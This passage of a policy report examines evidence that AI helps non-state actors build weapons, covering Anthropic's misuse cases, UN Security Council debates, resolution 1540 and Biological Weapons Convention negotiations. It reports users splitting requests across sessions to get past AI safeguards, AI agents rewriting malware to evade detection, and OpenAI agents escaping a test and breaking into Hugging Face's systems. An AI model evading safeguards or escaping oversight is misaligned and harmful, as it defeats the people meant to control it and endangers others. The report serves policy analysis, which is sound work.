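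The record also omits both plotters who gave up after a chatbot refused to help and those who used an open-weight model and then wiped their computers. Neither American case involves a bomber who failed without AI and then succeeded because it corrected a particular mistake, which would be better evidence of uplift.

### Rockets and drones

Companies that run AI models can sometimes watch a weapons project while it is under way. Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three based in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One is the case of the Moscow procurement manager, and in another, someone in China collected published information on microwave weapons and their suppliers. In the other four, people used Claude to develop weapons software or write specifications.

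A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. It carried out at least one launch. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, which steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

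The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because members split the work between sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that it could run offline without Claude.

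This is probably the clearest public example of AI doing skilled work for a weapons programme. The launch failed, which limits what the case proves about results, but failed tests are normal in rocket development, and the group could start diagnosing the fault the same day.

In Russia, a small team of freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. The case involves both weapons acquisition and autonomous weapons, since one AI system helped to build a weapon that another would control. Anthropic judged that the team was not part of the Russian state, although its members claimed to have state funding.

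In one of the remaining two cases, someone in China, probably connected to a defence manufacturer, drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude criticise each draft in the role of a hostile reviewer. In the other, a Chinese military researcher built software for planning attacks on radars and air defences. By the middle of the project, the software used targets in Taiwan as its default scenario.

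Anthropic says that in all four development cases the people involved already had the hardware and knew how to use it, and that AI supplied software and paperwork. This fits the view that AI helps existing programmes more than newcomers, but the cases are a poor sample, and outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account. The company sees only its own customers and chose the most notable cases it had found, so a complete beginner who asked a few clumsy questions would not have been included.

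### What the UN says about Islamic State

UN officials report twice a year to the Security Council on Islamic State, also known as ISIL or Da'esh. Their 2026 reports do not say that AI is helping the group make weapons, although they mention AI and drones so close together that a reader could easily think so.

According to the United Nations' *Twenty-second report of the Secretary-General on the threat posed by ISIL (Da’esh)* (2026), published in February, ISIL was using AI more skilfully, "primarily for propaganda purposes". It used AI tools and visual effects to radicalise and recruit people. The report states that this improvement was not a step change in operational capability. Presenting the report to the Council on 4 February, Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, warned that recruiters were using AI and other technologies to target young people and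 children in particular (United Nations, *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*, 2026).

The February report covers drones under a separate heading, on access to weapons. The group has identified them as a growth area, and its West African branch assembles them from imported commercial parts. The experts who monitor UN sanctions on Islamic State and Al-Qaida counted seven drone attacks by this branch between January and October 2025, up from one in all of 2024, and more than 500 attacks of all kinds in the same ten months (United Nations, *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council*, 2026). Drones therefore featured in less than 1.5% of the branch's attacks, although their use was growing quickly.

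The next report, in July, went further and described AI as a recurring feature of terrorist activity, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Investigators had found terrorists using AI to select targets, check for surveillance and evade the police.

UN officials again treated drones and AI mostly as separate problems when they presented the report on 5 August. Carmen Cantor, of the Council's counter-terrorism directorate, said that terrorists used AI tools, social media and encrypted messaging to spread propaganda, recruit, raise money and improve their operational capabilities. She described armed drones as a significant operational threat, including in parts of Africa. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Briefing on the Secretary-General's report*, an automatic transcript of the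 meeting.

Between February and August, the UN's account of Islamic State's use of AI widened from propaganda to planning attacks. Choosing a target and avoiding arrest are real steps towards an attack, but neither account describes AI helping the group to design or build a weapon. Some of the apparent change may reflect better detection, because police forces have learned to look for chatbot records.

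Propaganda can still affect weapons indirectly. If AI-made videos attract more recruits and money, a group may gain engineers and can buy more drone parts. In the earlier calculation, propaganda raises the number of attempts, while technical advice raises the chance that each one succeeds.

### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack requires nothing comparable to an enrichment plant or a supply of explosives. An AI agent can search for a weakness, write the code to exploit it, run the code and learn from the result within minutes. If malicious software counts as a weapon, as it does in the broader version of the claim that newspapers reported in 2023, the evidence of uplift is strongest for cyberattacks.

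The best-documented state case is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic says its findings agree with public reports tying the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it evaded them. This automatic rewriting removes much of the time that defenders used to gain when they learned to detect a tool.

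The hackers also used this operation to acquire weapons technology. They took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They then spent several days working out how the vision system was built and who supplied its parts.

Anthropic describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One of them started with a single stolen login token and had full control of a victim's cloud systems about three hours later. AI agents did nearly all of the work in another theft, which reached the accounts of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

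Smaller groups can now attempt surprisingly ambitious cyberattacks. A Chinese-speaking team that targeted roughly fifty organisations included two undergraduates. Its automated search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month. Anthropic concludes that the skill shown in an attack is no longer strong evidence of who carried it out.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in November 2026 that AI was making cyberattacks faster and cheaper, but not novel.

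The two assessments are mostly compatible. Many of Anthropic's cases began with stolen passwords, deceptive emails or exposed keys, all old problems. Exceptions included a lone activist who broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw. Anthropic also picked out its most notable cases, so ordinary attacks are probably less inventive.

Cyberattacks can do far more damage without being novel. Suppose a gang succeeds against one organisation in 200. If it attempts 100 attacks a month by hand, it will succeed once every two months on average. If AI agents let it attempt 5,000 a month, it will succeed about 25 times a month, even though no single attack is any better. Basic precautions against stolen passwords and deceptive emails would still stop many attacks, but not every hospital, school or small firm takes these precautions.

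Governments discuss state conduct online through the Global Mechanism on ICT (information and communications technology) security, a permanent UN forum that succeeded a working group that ran from 2021 to 2025. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) sets out the voluntary norms that the new forum inherits. The norms cover all malicious activity online, so they apply whether or not the attacker used AI. Under one norm, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online.

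The word "knowingly" creates a difficulty, because to hold a government responsible, other states have to show that it directed, funded or supported the attackers, or at least knew about them and tolerated them. Security Council Report explains that tracing an attack to a particular computer often does not reveal who ordered it. Investigators could once treat an advanced, months-long campaign as a hint that a state was involved. Now that two undergraduates can take part in one, a government can more plausibly say it did not know.

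## Debates in the Security Council and its committee on non-state actors

Since 2023 the Security Council has held several formal meetings on AI. Few of the speakers who warned that AI could help someone get a weapon offered evidence. Several members were more concerned with whether the Council should discuss AI at all. The committee that oversees resolution 1540, the Council's binding rules on non-state actors, has had a similar argument.

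### Warnings in 2023

The United Arab Emirates raised the subject in March 2023, four months before Cleverly did. Its deputy ambassador, Mohamed Abushahab, warned a Council briefing on resolution 1540 that AI might help non-state actors obtain or build weapons of mass destruction. In his statement, published by the UAE Mission to the UN, he asked governments and technology companies to develop safeguards together, but he gave no example of such misuse.

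At the Council's first meeting on AI that July, only three of the fifteen members said AI could help someone make these weapons. According to the meeting's official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), two of the three, Britain and Albania, gave no evidence. Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, mentioned the design of advanced biological weapons in a list that also included disinformation and cyberweapons.

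Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, was alarmed by "the news" that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and could design new pathogens. The claim about compounds almost certainly refers to the experiment by Urbina and colleagues, which produced predictions that nobody tested. The claim about pathogens was premature, since researchers did not report the first complete virus genomes designed by AI until two years later.

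António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale. He said AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting infrastructure and UN peacekeeping operations, but he described no specific attack and no case involving other weapons. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the IAEA as one possible model. But he said AI tools can move around the world almost without trace, which is hard to reconcile with that model because IAEA inspectors need to count and locate nuclear material.

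Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that the same AI system might help with both biology and biological weapons. He supported this with examples of general progress in AI, which in ten years had gone from playing old computer games to beating military pilots in simulated fights. These examples showed that AI was improving quickly, but not that it helped anyone make a weapon. His more useful point was that there were no agreed standards for testing AI systems for misuse, so governments had to rely on companies that knew much more than they did.

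China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that terrorists or extremists misusing AI would pose a significant threat to international peace, but he gave no example. He also accused certain developed countries of obstructing other countries' technological progress. China has continued to make both points. They limit the remedies it will accept, because export controls are one of the main ways to keep technology from terrorists.

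Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, came closest to describing actual use of AI by terrorists. He said that groups in Africa might be experimenting with AI technologies, including drones. He wanted the UN's whole membership, not just the Council, to develop the principles for AI. França Danese agreed. He argued that it was too early to treat AI mainly as a security matter, because most of its effects would come from peaceful uses, and that the General Assembly was the best place for a long-term discussion.

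Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, spoke last and questioned the reason for the meeting. He said Britain's concept note contained no concrete arguments linking AI to international peace and security. He then read out a chatbot's answer to the question of whether AI threatened peace, and said that AI agreed with him that the link was "somewhat artificial". But the chatbot's answer was that AI could pose certain threats, including cyberweapons.

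Polyanskiy was largely right that the concept note lacked evidence. But that was a reason to look for some, and he thought the expert discussion needed to do so would probably take years.

### The argument about evidence in 2024

At the Council's second formal meeting on AI, in December 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, directly challenged the warnings. According to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts, he said there was no evidence that existing AI significantly increased threats compared with older tools such as "search engines and textbooks".

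LeCun cited no studies, but the best-known ones at the time largely supported his claim. Earlier that year, RAND and OpenAI had found that chatbots gave people little or no measurable help in planning a biological attack. Later trials found large gains in planning, which makes his claim hard to defend there, but it still fits the results for beginners in the laboratory fairly well. He also had an interest in the question, since Meta published the open-weight Llama models and he used the same speech to ask governments not to hinder such models.

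South Korea was the only member to say that AI could worsen the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Its representative pointed to North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes, but did not say that AI had helped with the thefts. Britain spoke mostly about military AI, peacekeeping and help for poorer countries, and did not repeat Cleverly's warning.

The United States had called the meeting. Its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the Council should help to set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI, which he compared with terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, threats the Council had learned to deal with. Russia's representative replied that the Council was the wrong place to consider AI as a subject in itself. He thought it was too early to move talks on military AI out of the existing expert groups, let alone to consider how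 AI affected non-proliferation.

### The American reversal in 2025

By the next debate, on 24 September 2025, the American government and its position had changed. Yoshua Bengio told the Council by video that AI's risks included malicious use in biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he took these risks from a report, evidently the international AI safety review that he chairs. The report was better support than earlier speakers had given, because it summarises published research and records where experts disagree.

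The American representative said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The representative also described "so-called 'existential risks'" as one of several ideological fixations that endangered progress, and therefore rejected both the remedy that Blinken had supported and at least some of the reasons for it.

The two speeches conflict less over weapons than they appear to. "Existential risk" usually means a threat to humanity's survival, and a biological attack could kill thousands of people without being one. A government can also believe that AI helps people make biological weapons and still prefer to deal with the problem through its own laws. The United States had addressed these weapons the day before, when its president proposed using AI to verify the ban on them.

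Yemen's representative, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, warned that terrorists with AI could cause uncontrollable escalation. He cited attacks on ships in the Red Sea by the Houthis, the armed movement that holds much of northern Yemen, but did not show that AI had played a part in the attacks. Anthropic later provided more relevant evidence when it reported that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets.

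Speakers raised so many other subjects that weapons acquisition received little attention. An analysis by the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, lists peacekeeping, disinformation, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and unequal access to the internet among these subjects. It suggests that the Council narrow its focus if it wants to do more on AI. Slovenia proposed, as a modest first step, that members receive regular briefings on how AI affects the conflicts already on their agenda.

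### The meetings of 2026

Terrorists' use of AI came up again on 11 September 2026, when the Council marked 25 years since the attacks on the United States. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) lists recruitment and attack planning as the expected concerns. Members planned to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, a formal text that all fifteen have to accept. Negotiations had reportedly been tense, partly because of the wording on new technology.

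Twelve days later France chaired a meeting on the most advanced AI systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that the Council has a role because AI makes dual-use expertise in cyber, biological and chemical matters more accessible. This argument is more careful than Cleverly's because it explains why the Council should be involved. The Council acts on threats to peace, and in 2004 it had already declared the spread of biological and chemical weapons to be such a threat.

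Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most specific proposal on weapons. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The headline of Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) calls this a ban on "AI bioweapons", which could suggest that AI had created a new type of weapon.

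Such an agreement would forbid very little that is legal now. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits its members from developing these weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw their development by non-state actors. The agreement's value would depend on another of Amodei's proposals, which calls for systems that let states assess advanced AI models and verify each other's commitments. Those systems would be much harder to negotiate, because governments and companies would have to let outsiders examine valuable and secret technology.

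Bengio brought much stronger evidence than he had the year before, but it concerned a different danger. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

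The incident shows that AI agents can carry out serious cyberattacks without being told to, but it is not evidence that AI helps people obtain chemical or biological weapons. Press coverage had the same emphasis. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) opens with the fear that AI could improve itself and escape human control.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded to the attack on his company by warning against frightening stories about AI and asking for more open-source tools. He thought the biggest danger was that only a few companies or countries would have powerful AI. His argument works best for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software update.

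The governments still disagreed widely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and said that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Britain's foreign secretary called for more openness from companies and better protection against AI accidents. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes the Russian and British positions.

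Guterres raised the subject again on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. He said that AI for choosing military targets was within reach of non-state armed groups as well as states. He mentioned the life sciences only in a list of areas where AI could increase risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he asked for common methods of evaluating and verifying the risks of advanced AI. Clark had asked for much the same in 2023.

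Nobody at the 2023 or 2024 meetings cited a study comparing what people could do with and without AI, so any claim in those speeches that AI helps terrorists get weapons is an opinion. The lack of evidence in the speeches is also a poor guide to how dangerous AI is, because ambassadors usually speak for only a few minutes and a government with secret intelligence about a weapons programme is unlikely to disclose it publicly.

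### What resolution 1540 requires

The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. Governments had worried since the attacks of September 2001 that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction. In February 2004, A. Q. Khan confessed on Pakistani television to selling nuclear technology abroad. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the existing treaties had different members and rules. An American-led scheme to intercept suspicious shipments was voluntary and open only to invited countries.

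Some governments objected that the Council should not make laws for the whole world. India complained that the Council wanted both to define the rules and to monitor them, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" The drafters responded by adding references to cooperation through international and regional organisations. A binding Council resolution on AI would face the same objection, because the Council's fifteen members would again be writing rules for all 193 UN member states.

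The resolution requires each state to have laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These laws must also cover people who attempt, assist or finance any of this. States must keep account of sensitive materials, guard them, and control their borders and exports.

The resolution does not specify what penalties these laws should carry or define the "appropriate effective" measures it calls for. States report to the 1540 Committee on what they have done. By August 2025, 185 had sent at least one report and eight had not, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. A government may describe its laws in a report without enforcing them.

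The committee also connects states that need help to states or organisations that offer it. In the same update, its chair counted 33 requests for assistance from 24 countries. A small group of experts supports this work, but it has no agreed authority to approach a government unprompted. It also cannot tell a state which of the resolution's many duties to deal with first, which hinders poor countries with few specialists.

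### How far the resolution reaches AI

Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, but its ban on weapons work by non-state actors applies whatever tools they use. It covers a person who tries to make a nerve agent with a chatbot's advice just as it covers someone who uses a textbook. The resolution's controls on materials are narrower and extend to "technology" only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list already covers it.

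The table applies these rules to five situations.

| Situation | What the resolution requires | What each state has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a chatbot while trying to make a nerve agent for an attack | A law against the attempt | When asking questions becomes an attempt |
| A chemist knowingly runs a design tool for a terrorist group | A law against assisting the group | How to prove what the chemist knew |
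| A company's chatbot gives dangerous advice to a stranger | No specific duty for the company | Whether companies must test models, block answers or report users |
| A developer releases an open-weight model | No specific duty, unless the model counts as controlled technology | Whether to put such models on a national control list |
| A company exports software that is on a control list | Effective export controls | Which customers may have a licence |

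One reading is that the resolution's existing duties are enough. The resolution concerns weapons and the people who seek them, so it does not need a new clause for every new technology. A rule that named today's chatbots might also be out of date before most countries had put it into law. This reading is convincing when applied to users who intend to make a weapon and to anyone who knowingly helps them.

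The other reading is that states need clearer instructions about the supply of AI. One country could require companies to test their models for biological risks while another allowed anyone to publish anything, and both could believe they were complying with the resolution. An attacker could then download a model released in the more permissive country. This reading is stronger as applied to companies and developers, because the resolution gives governments little guidance on what to require of them.

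Clearer instructions may not require a new resolution. The committee uses a standard form, the matrix, to record how each state carries out its duties, and last revised it in 2017. In August 2025 South Korea's representative asked the committee to consider whether the form still suited current science and technology. Adding a few questions about biological design software or dangerous advice from chatbots would create no new legal duty, but officials would have to find out who in their government was responsible for these issues.

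In 2023, Germany and the UN's disarmament office brought export officials and universities together, partly to produce simple guidance on transfers of "intangible technology", such as knowledge and computer files. Such guidance could help a university decide whether to send a design model to a foreign laboratory. It would be less useful for a model that anyone can download, because the developer never learns who has it.

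### The committee's dispute over new technology

At the August 2025 briefing, Algeria's representative said rapid technological progress, including AI, had intensified the threat of non-state actors getting weapons of mass destruction. Russia's representative objected to bringing subjects such as digital development and information security into the committee's work. He said the resolution already placed serious obligations on national authorities, and nobody should use those obligations as a pretext to interfere in a state's internal affairs.

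The American representative accused Russia of preventing the committee's experts from attending events, including some on the development of synthetic pathogens. He also accused China of blocking the committee's 2025 programme of work by spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade. China's representative rejected the accusation. If its experts cannot attend events on synthetic pathogens, the committee is unlikely to give good advice about AI that designs them.

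At the next briefing, on 16 March 2026, China was the only member to mention AI by name (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*, 2026). Its representative listed AI as a risk alongside 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology, and asked all countries to prevent non-state actors from abusing these technologies. The representative also opposed the abuse of export controls and supported developing countries' right to peaceful technology. China thus agrees with Western governments about the danger but disagrees with them about export controls, one of the remedies they favour most.

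Other members spoke more generally. Latvia's representative said that dual-use technologies, synthetic biology and cyber sabotage had made weapons easier to obtain, and Britain's said that the rapid spread of advanced technology had made the threat more acute. Panama's representative pointed to the growing transfer of knowledge in intangible form. None of them described a case of AI helping a non-state actor. France's representative mentioned chemical attacks by Islamic State in Syria. Those attacks are good evidence that terrorists will use these weapons, but they have no reported connection with AI.

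Russia again called it unacceptable to add the development of new technologies to the committee's work. That position is hard to reconcile with resolution 2663, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2022 to extend the committee's mandate for ten years. As Abushahab pointed out in 2023, the resolution calls for efforts to keep up with changing risks and rapid advances in science and technology. Russia's stronger argument is that the committee struggles with its existing work.

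In March 2026 the committee had no chair, because the Council's members could not agree on how to share out such posts. It had only six of its nine experts, though it had agreed on a programme of work for the year. In 2011 the Council had asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide to help states carry out the resolution, and the committee approved its first, on export controls, in December 2025. If guidance on a particular AI model took that long, most people would have stopped using the model long before the guidance arrived.

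The next opportunity is the committee's full review of how states carry out the resolution, due by December 2027. The committee works by consensus, so Pakistan or Russia, for example, could block a new question on its form. Of the two, only Russia could also veto a Council resolution.

### The General Assembly and the choice of forum

Most of the UN's general work on AI takes place in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping countries to develop and use AI, both by consensus. South Korea and the Netherlands introduced a resolution on military AI the same year, and 165 states supported it in committee. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers at the Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

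Besides the scientific panel, the Assembly has set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Like the panel, it deals only with non-military AI. This excludes armies' use of AI, but does not clearly exclude a terrorist's use of a civilian chatbot to ask about pathogens. The panel has already treated such misuse as part of its job. A state's secret weapons programme is harder to include, because that state could object that the subject was military.

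The resolutions on military AI do not fill this gap well because they mainly cover how armed forces use AI and whether that use complies with international law. If a government used a drug-discovery program to look for new poisons, diplomats in either set of talks could say the problem belonged in the other.

Ghana and Brazil preferred the Assembly because its decisions represent nearly every country, including those that worry about losing access to technology. The Council has far fewer members but can impose legal duties, as it did on this subject in resolution 1540. The Assembly's bodies could assess the evidence, and the Council could decide whether those duties need to change.

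The main obstacle to this is political. The United States now resists global governance of AI in any forum. China wants it to run mainly through the UN, but objects to rules that restrict developing countries' access to AI. The two have nevertheless made a narrow bilateral agreement on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as one of several efforts outside the UN's universal bodies. The agreement suggests they can cooperate on a specific danger even if they disagree about who should govern AI.

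Russia's position leaves the fewest forums for discussing AI and weapons. Russia argues that the Council should not take up AI because specialised bodies exist, but it also opposes discussing new technology in the Council's own specialised committee on non-state actors. If members accepted both objections, the question of AI and biological or chemical weapons would be left to the treaties that ban those weapons.

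## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. By August 2025 it had 189 states parties, and eight countries remained outside it, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Since 2023, its members have been negotiating how to strengthen it. The chair of those negotiations and the UN secretary-general have both cited AI as a reason to finish them.

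### Why the ban already covers AI-designed agents

Article I forbids states parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins (poisons that living things produce) of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

The article covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" rather than listing diseases, so it applies to a virus that someone designed with AI just as it applies to one from a sick animal. The five-yearly review conferences have repeatedly confirmed that the ban extends to new developments in science. The ban also covers agents that attack crops, livestock or materials. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the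 UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, calls for new measures to cover all of these threats as well as those that AI makes possible.

Article I doesn't mention the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned in war. States parties later agreed that use would also breach the Convention, since using a weapon requires possessing it, which Article I bans.

Whether work is legal depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. The AI-designed viruses that the chair mentioned in August 2026 are legal because researchers made them to treat infections. This purpose test has kept the treaty up to date for fifty years without amendment, but it is hard to enforce because an inspector who finds a fermenter or a design program still has to work out what it is for.

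The Convention bans developing biological weapons but does not define "develop" or expressly ban research, and AI makes this old uncertainty more important. If a military laboratory used AI to design a more contagious virus but never built it, the government could say it was studying a possible threat. Other countries could reasonably call the work the first stage of a weapon, and the computer file would not show which account was true.

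The Convention reaches companies and individuals through a duty on each state party to prohibit the same activities on its own territory.

### What the Convention lacks

In December 2026, Guterres listed the Convention's main gaps: it has no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify that states comply (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

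The convention has a secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, with four staff. States parties are also supposed to send in yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. Some states send incomplete reports or none, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the reports that do arrive are true.

The Convention has relied on ad hoc panels and occasional papers from national delegations for scientific advice (International Science Council, 2025). States review scientific developments together at the review conferences. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the third day of the last conference, in 2022, and the next is due in 2027. AI chatbots will therefore have been in wide use for more than four years before states properly consider them at a review conference.

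In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the convention through declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and could expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The negotiators needed consensus, so the talks stopped, although some delegations wanted to continue. For the next two decades, states parties could not agree to resume negotiations on verification.

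Despite these weaknesses, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events, who has reported on the Convention's meetings since 2006, gives the treaty much of the credit.

### The working group and its seven topics

The United States itself proposed a new working group in 2021, as CBW Events reports, and the review conference of 2022 set one up. The group received 60 days of meetings over four years to recommend measures on seven topics:

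- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for countries under biological attack, and preparation for such attacks
- organisation and finance.

AI falls mainly under scientific developments. It is also relevant to verification, where it might help find violations, and to national implementation, where governments have to decide what to require of laboratories and companies.

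The conference also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation. The group works by consensus and will report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which must also agree before anything takes effect.

### How a science body would deal with AI

Some governments wanted a small committee of specialists, which could work quickly, and others wanted a body open to every country. By 2025 most delegations that expressed a preference supported combining the two. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (1 October 2025) sets out three parts.

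| Part | Members | Who chooses them | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that nominates one | Each government | A broad yearly review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting Committee | 25 experts | The review conference, from governments' nominees | Findings and recommendations on the same topics |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 people, including outside experts | The group's chair proposes them, and states parties can object | A detailed study of one question |

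Under this draft, the review conference would choose broad themes, such as AI and biology, by consensus. The Review Group would meet for four days a year to survey the subject, and the Reporting Committee would then hold two three-day meetings to write its report. Neither body could make decisions for governments, but both could record minority views, so experts would not have to agree on how much AI helps novices.

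This process is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Suppose researchers publish an important result in September. States parties could assign the topic at their annual meeting in December, the Review Group would meet within 90 days, and the Reporting Committee's findings would reach the next annual meeting, about 15 months after the result was published.

A temporary working group could be faster. In February 2026 delegates agreed that such a group would need 60 days' notice before meeting, or less if its members accepted a shorter period, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But under the draft, an objection from a single state party could stop the group from forming.

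Delegates argued on 18 August 2026 about how often the scientists should report. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, Britain said that holding five annual reports until a review conference would seriously undermine the advice. Panama also said that five years was too long to wait. Russia replied that Article XII of the Convention assigns the review of science to the review conferences. Iran wanted the Reporting Committee's work to go through the Review Group first.

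The next day they reached a compromise. The Review Group would report to states parties every year, and the review conference would receive a five-year compilation. Annual reports are much better for AI than a report every five years. However, the specialists' findings would have to pass through a larger group to which every government could nominate a member, which gives governments another chance to soften an unwelcome conclusion.

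Delegates also disagreed about whether experts should declare conflicts of interest. The question matters for AI because many of the people who know the most capable models work for the companies that sell them. Canada said such declarations were routine in science, and the United States said they should inform governments without disqualifying anyone. Russia feared that states could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work.

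The chair asked what would happen to an expert who lied. Britain suggested that the head of the relevant body could review the person's membership. India preferred to make the declarations voluntary, which would avoid the problem of punishment, but the people with the most to hide might not make them.

### The Trieste trial run

In February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership held a trial meeting of scientific advisers on the subject of AI in Trieste, Italy, which offers an example of what this kind of advice might look like. The participants stressed the gap between designing an agent on a computer and making it in a laboratory.

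This point would help a diplomat who had heard only that AI "can design pathogens", because it shows where controls might still stop someone. A meeting of this kind can explain trial results to governments with few specialists of their own, though it cannot measure uplift.

The exercise also shows how quickly such advice needs updating. Nineteen months later, researchers reported the first complete virus genomes designed by AI, and by 2026 AI agents could operate some laboratory equipment. The point about physical work remained largely correct, but a government relying on the 2024 advice would have underestimated how much of that work software could direct. If the Trieste group had been the Convention's official science body and had reported only to review conferences, it would not have delivered its advice until 2027.

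Science academies ran the exercise, so it did not test the political difficulties. No government had to approve AI as a theme, and the experts' work did not have to pass through a group of national nominees before reaching readers.

### The cooperation mechanism

Political support for the science body depends on the other mechanism, which would help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. Article X of the Convention gives states parties a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for such purposes. Many developing countries regard this right as what they receive in return for giving up biological weapons. An agreement to improve how states carry out Article X was central to the 2022 consensus.

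Under the October 2025 draft, a steering group of 20 states would recommend projects such as laboratory training and disease surveillance, and all states parties would approve them as a package. A voluntary fund would pay for the projects, but recipients would contribute 5% of a project's cost if they were among the poorest countries or small island states, and 10% otherwise.

A training programme of this kind could give more countries the expertise to judge claims about AI. But the mechanism will achieve little if donors just move existing aid into it. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) complains that delegates rarely asked how to design the fund to attract new money.

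The two mechanisms are part of one report, so a dispute over the fund can delay the science body even if nobody objects to it. This is partly why delegates arranged the texts on the two mechanisms to mirror each other. The link also protects the countries that care most about cooperation, because the others cannot accept the science body without the fund.

### From deadlock to 90.6%

In December 2024, many governments supported holding a special conference in 2025 to adopt both mechanisms. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the group's session that month because it interpreted the group's mandate differently.

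The working group then missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. When time ran out at its session that December, delegates had reached only the top of page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of the text. CBW Events blames much of the delay on Iran, which repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier meetings. The revised draft was four pages longer than the one they started with.

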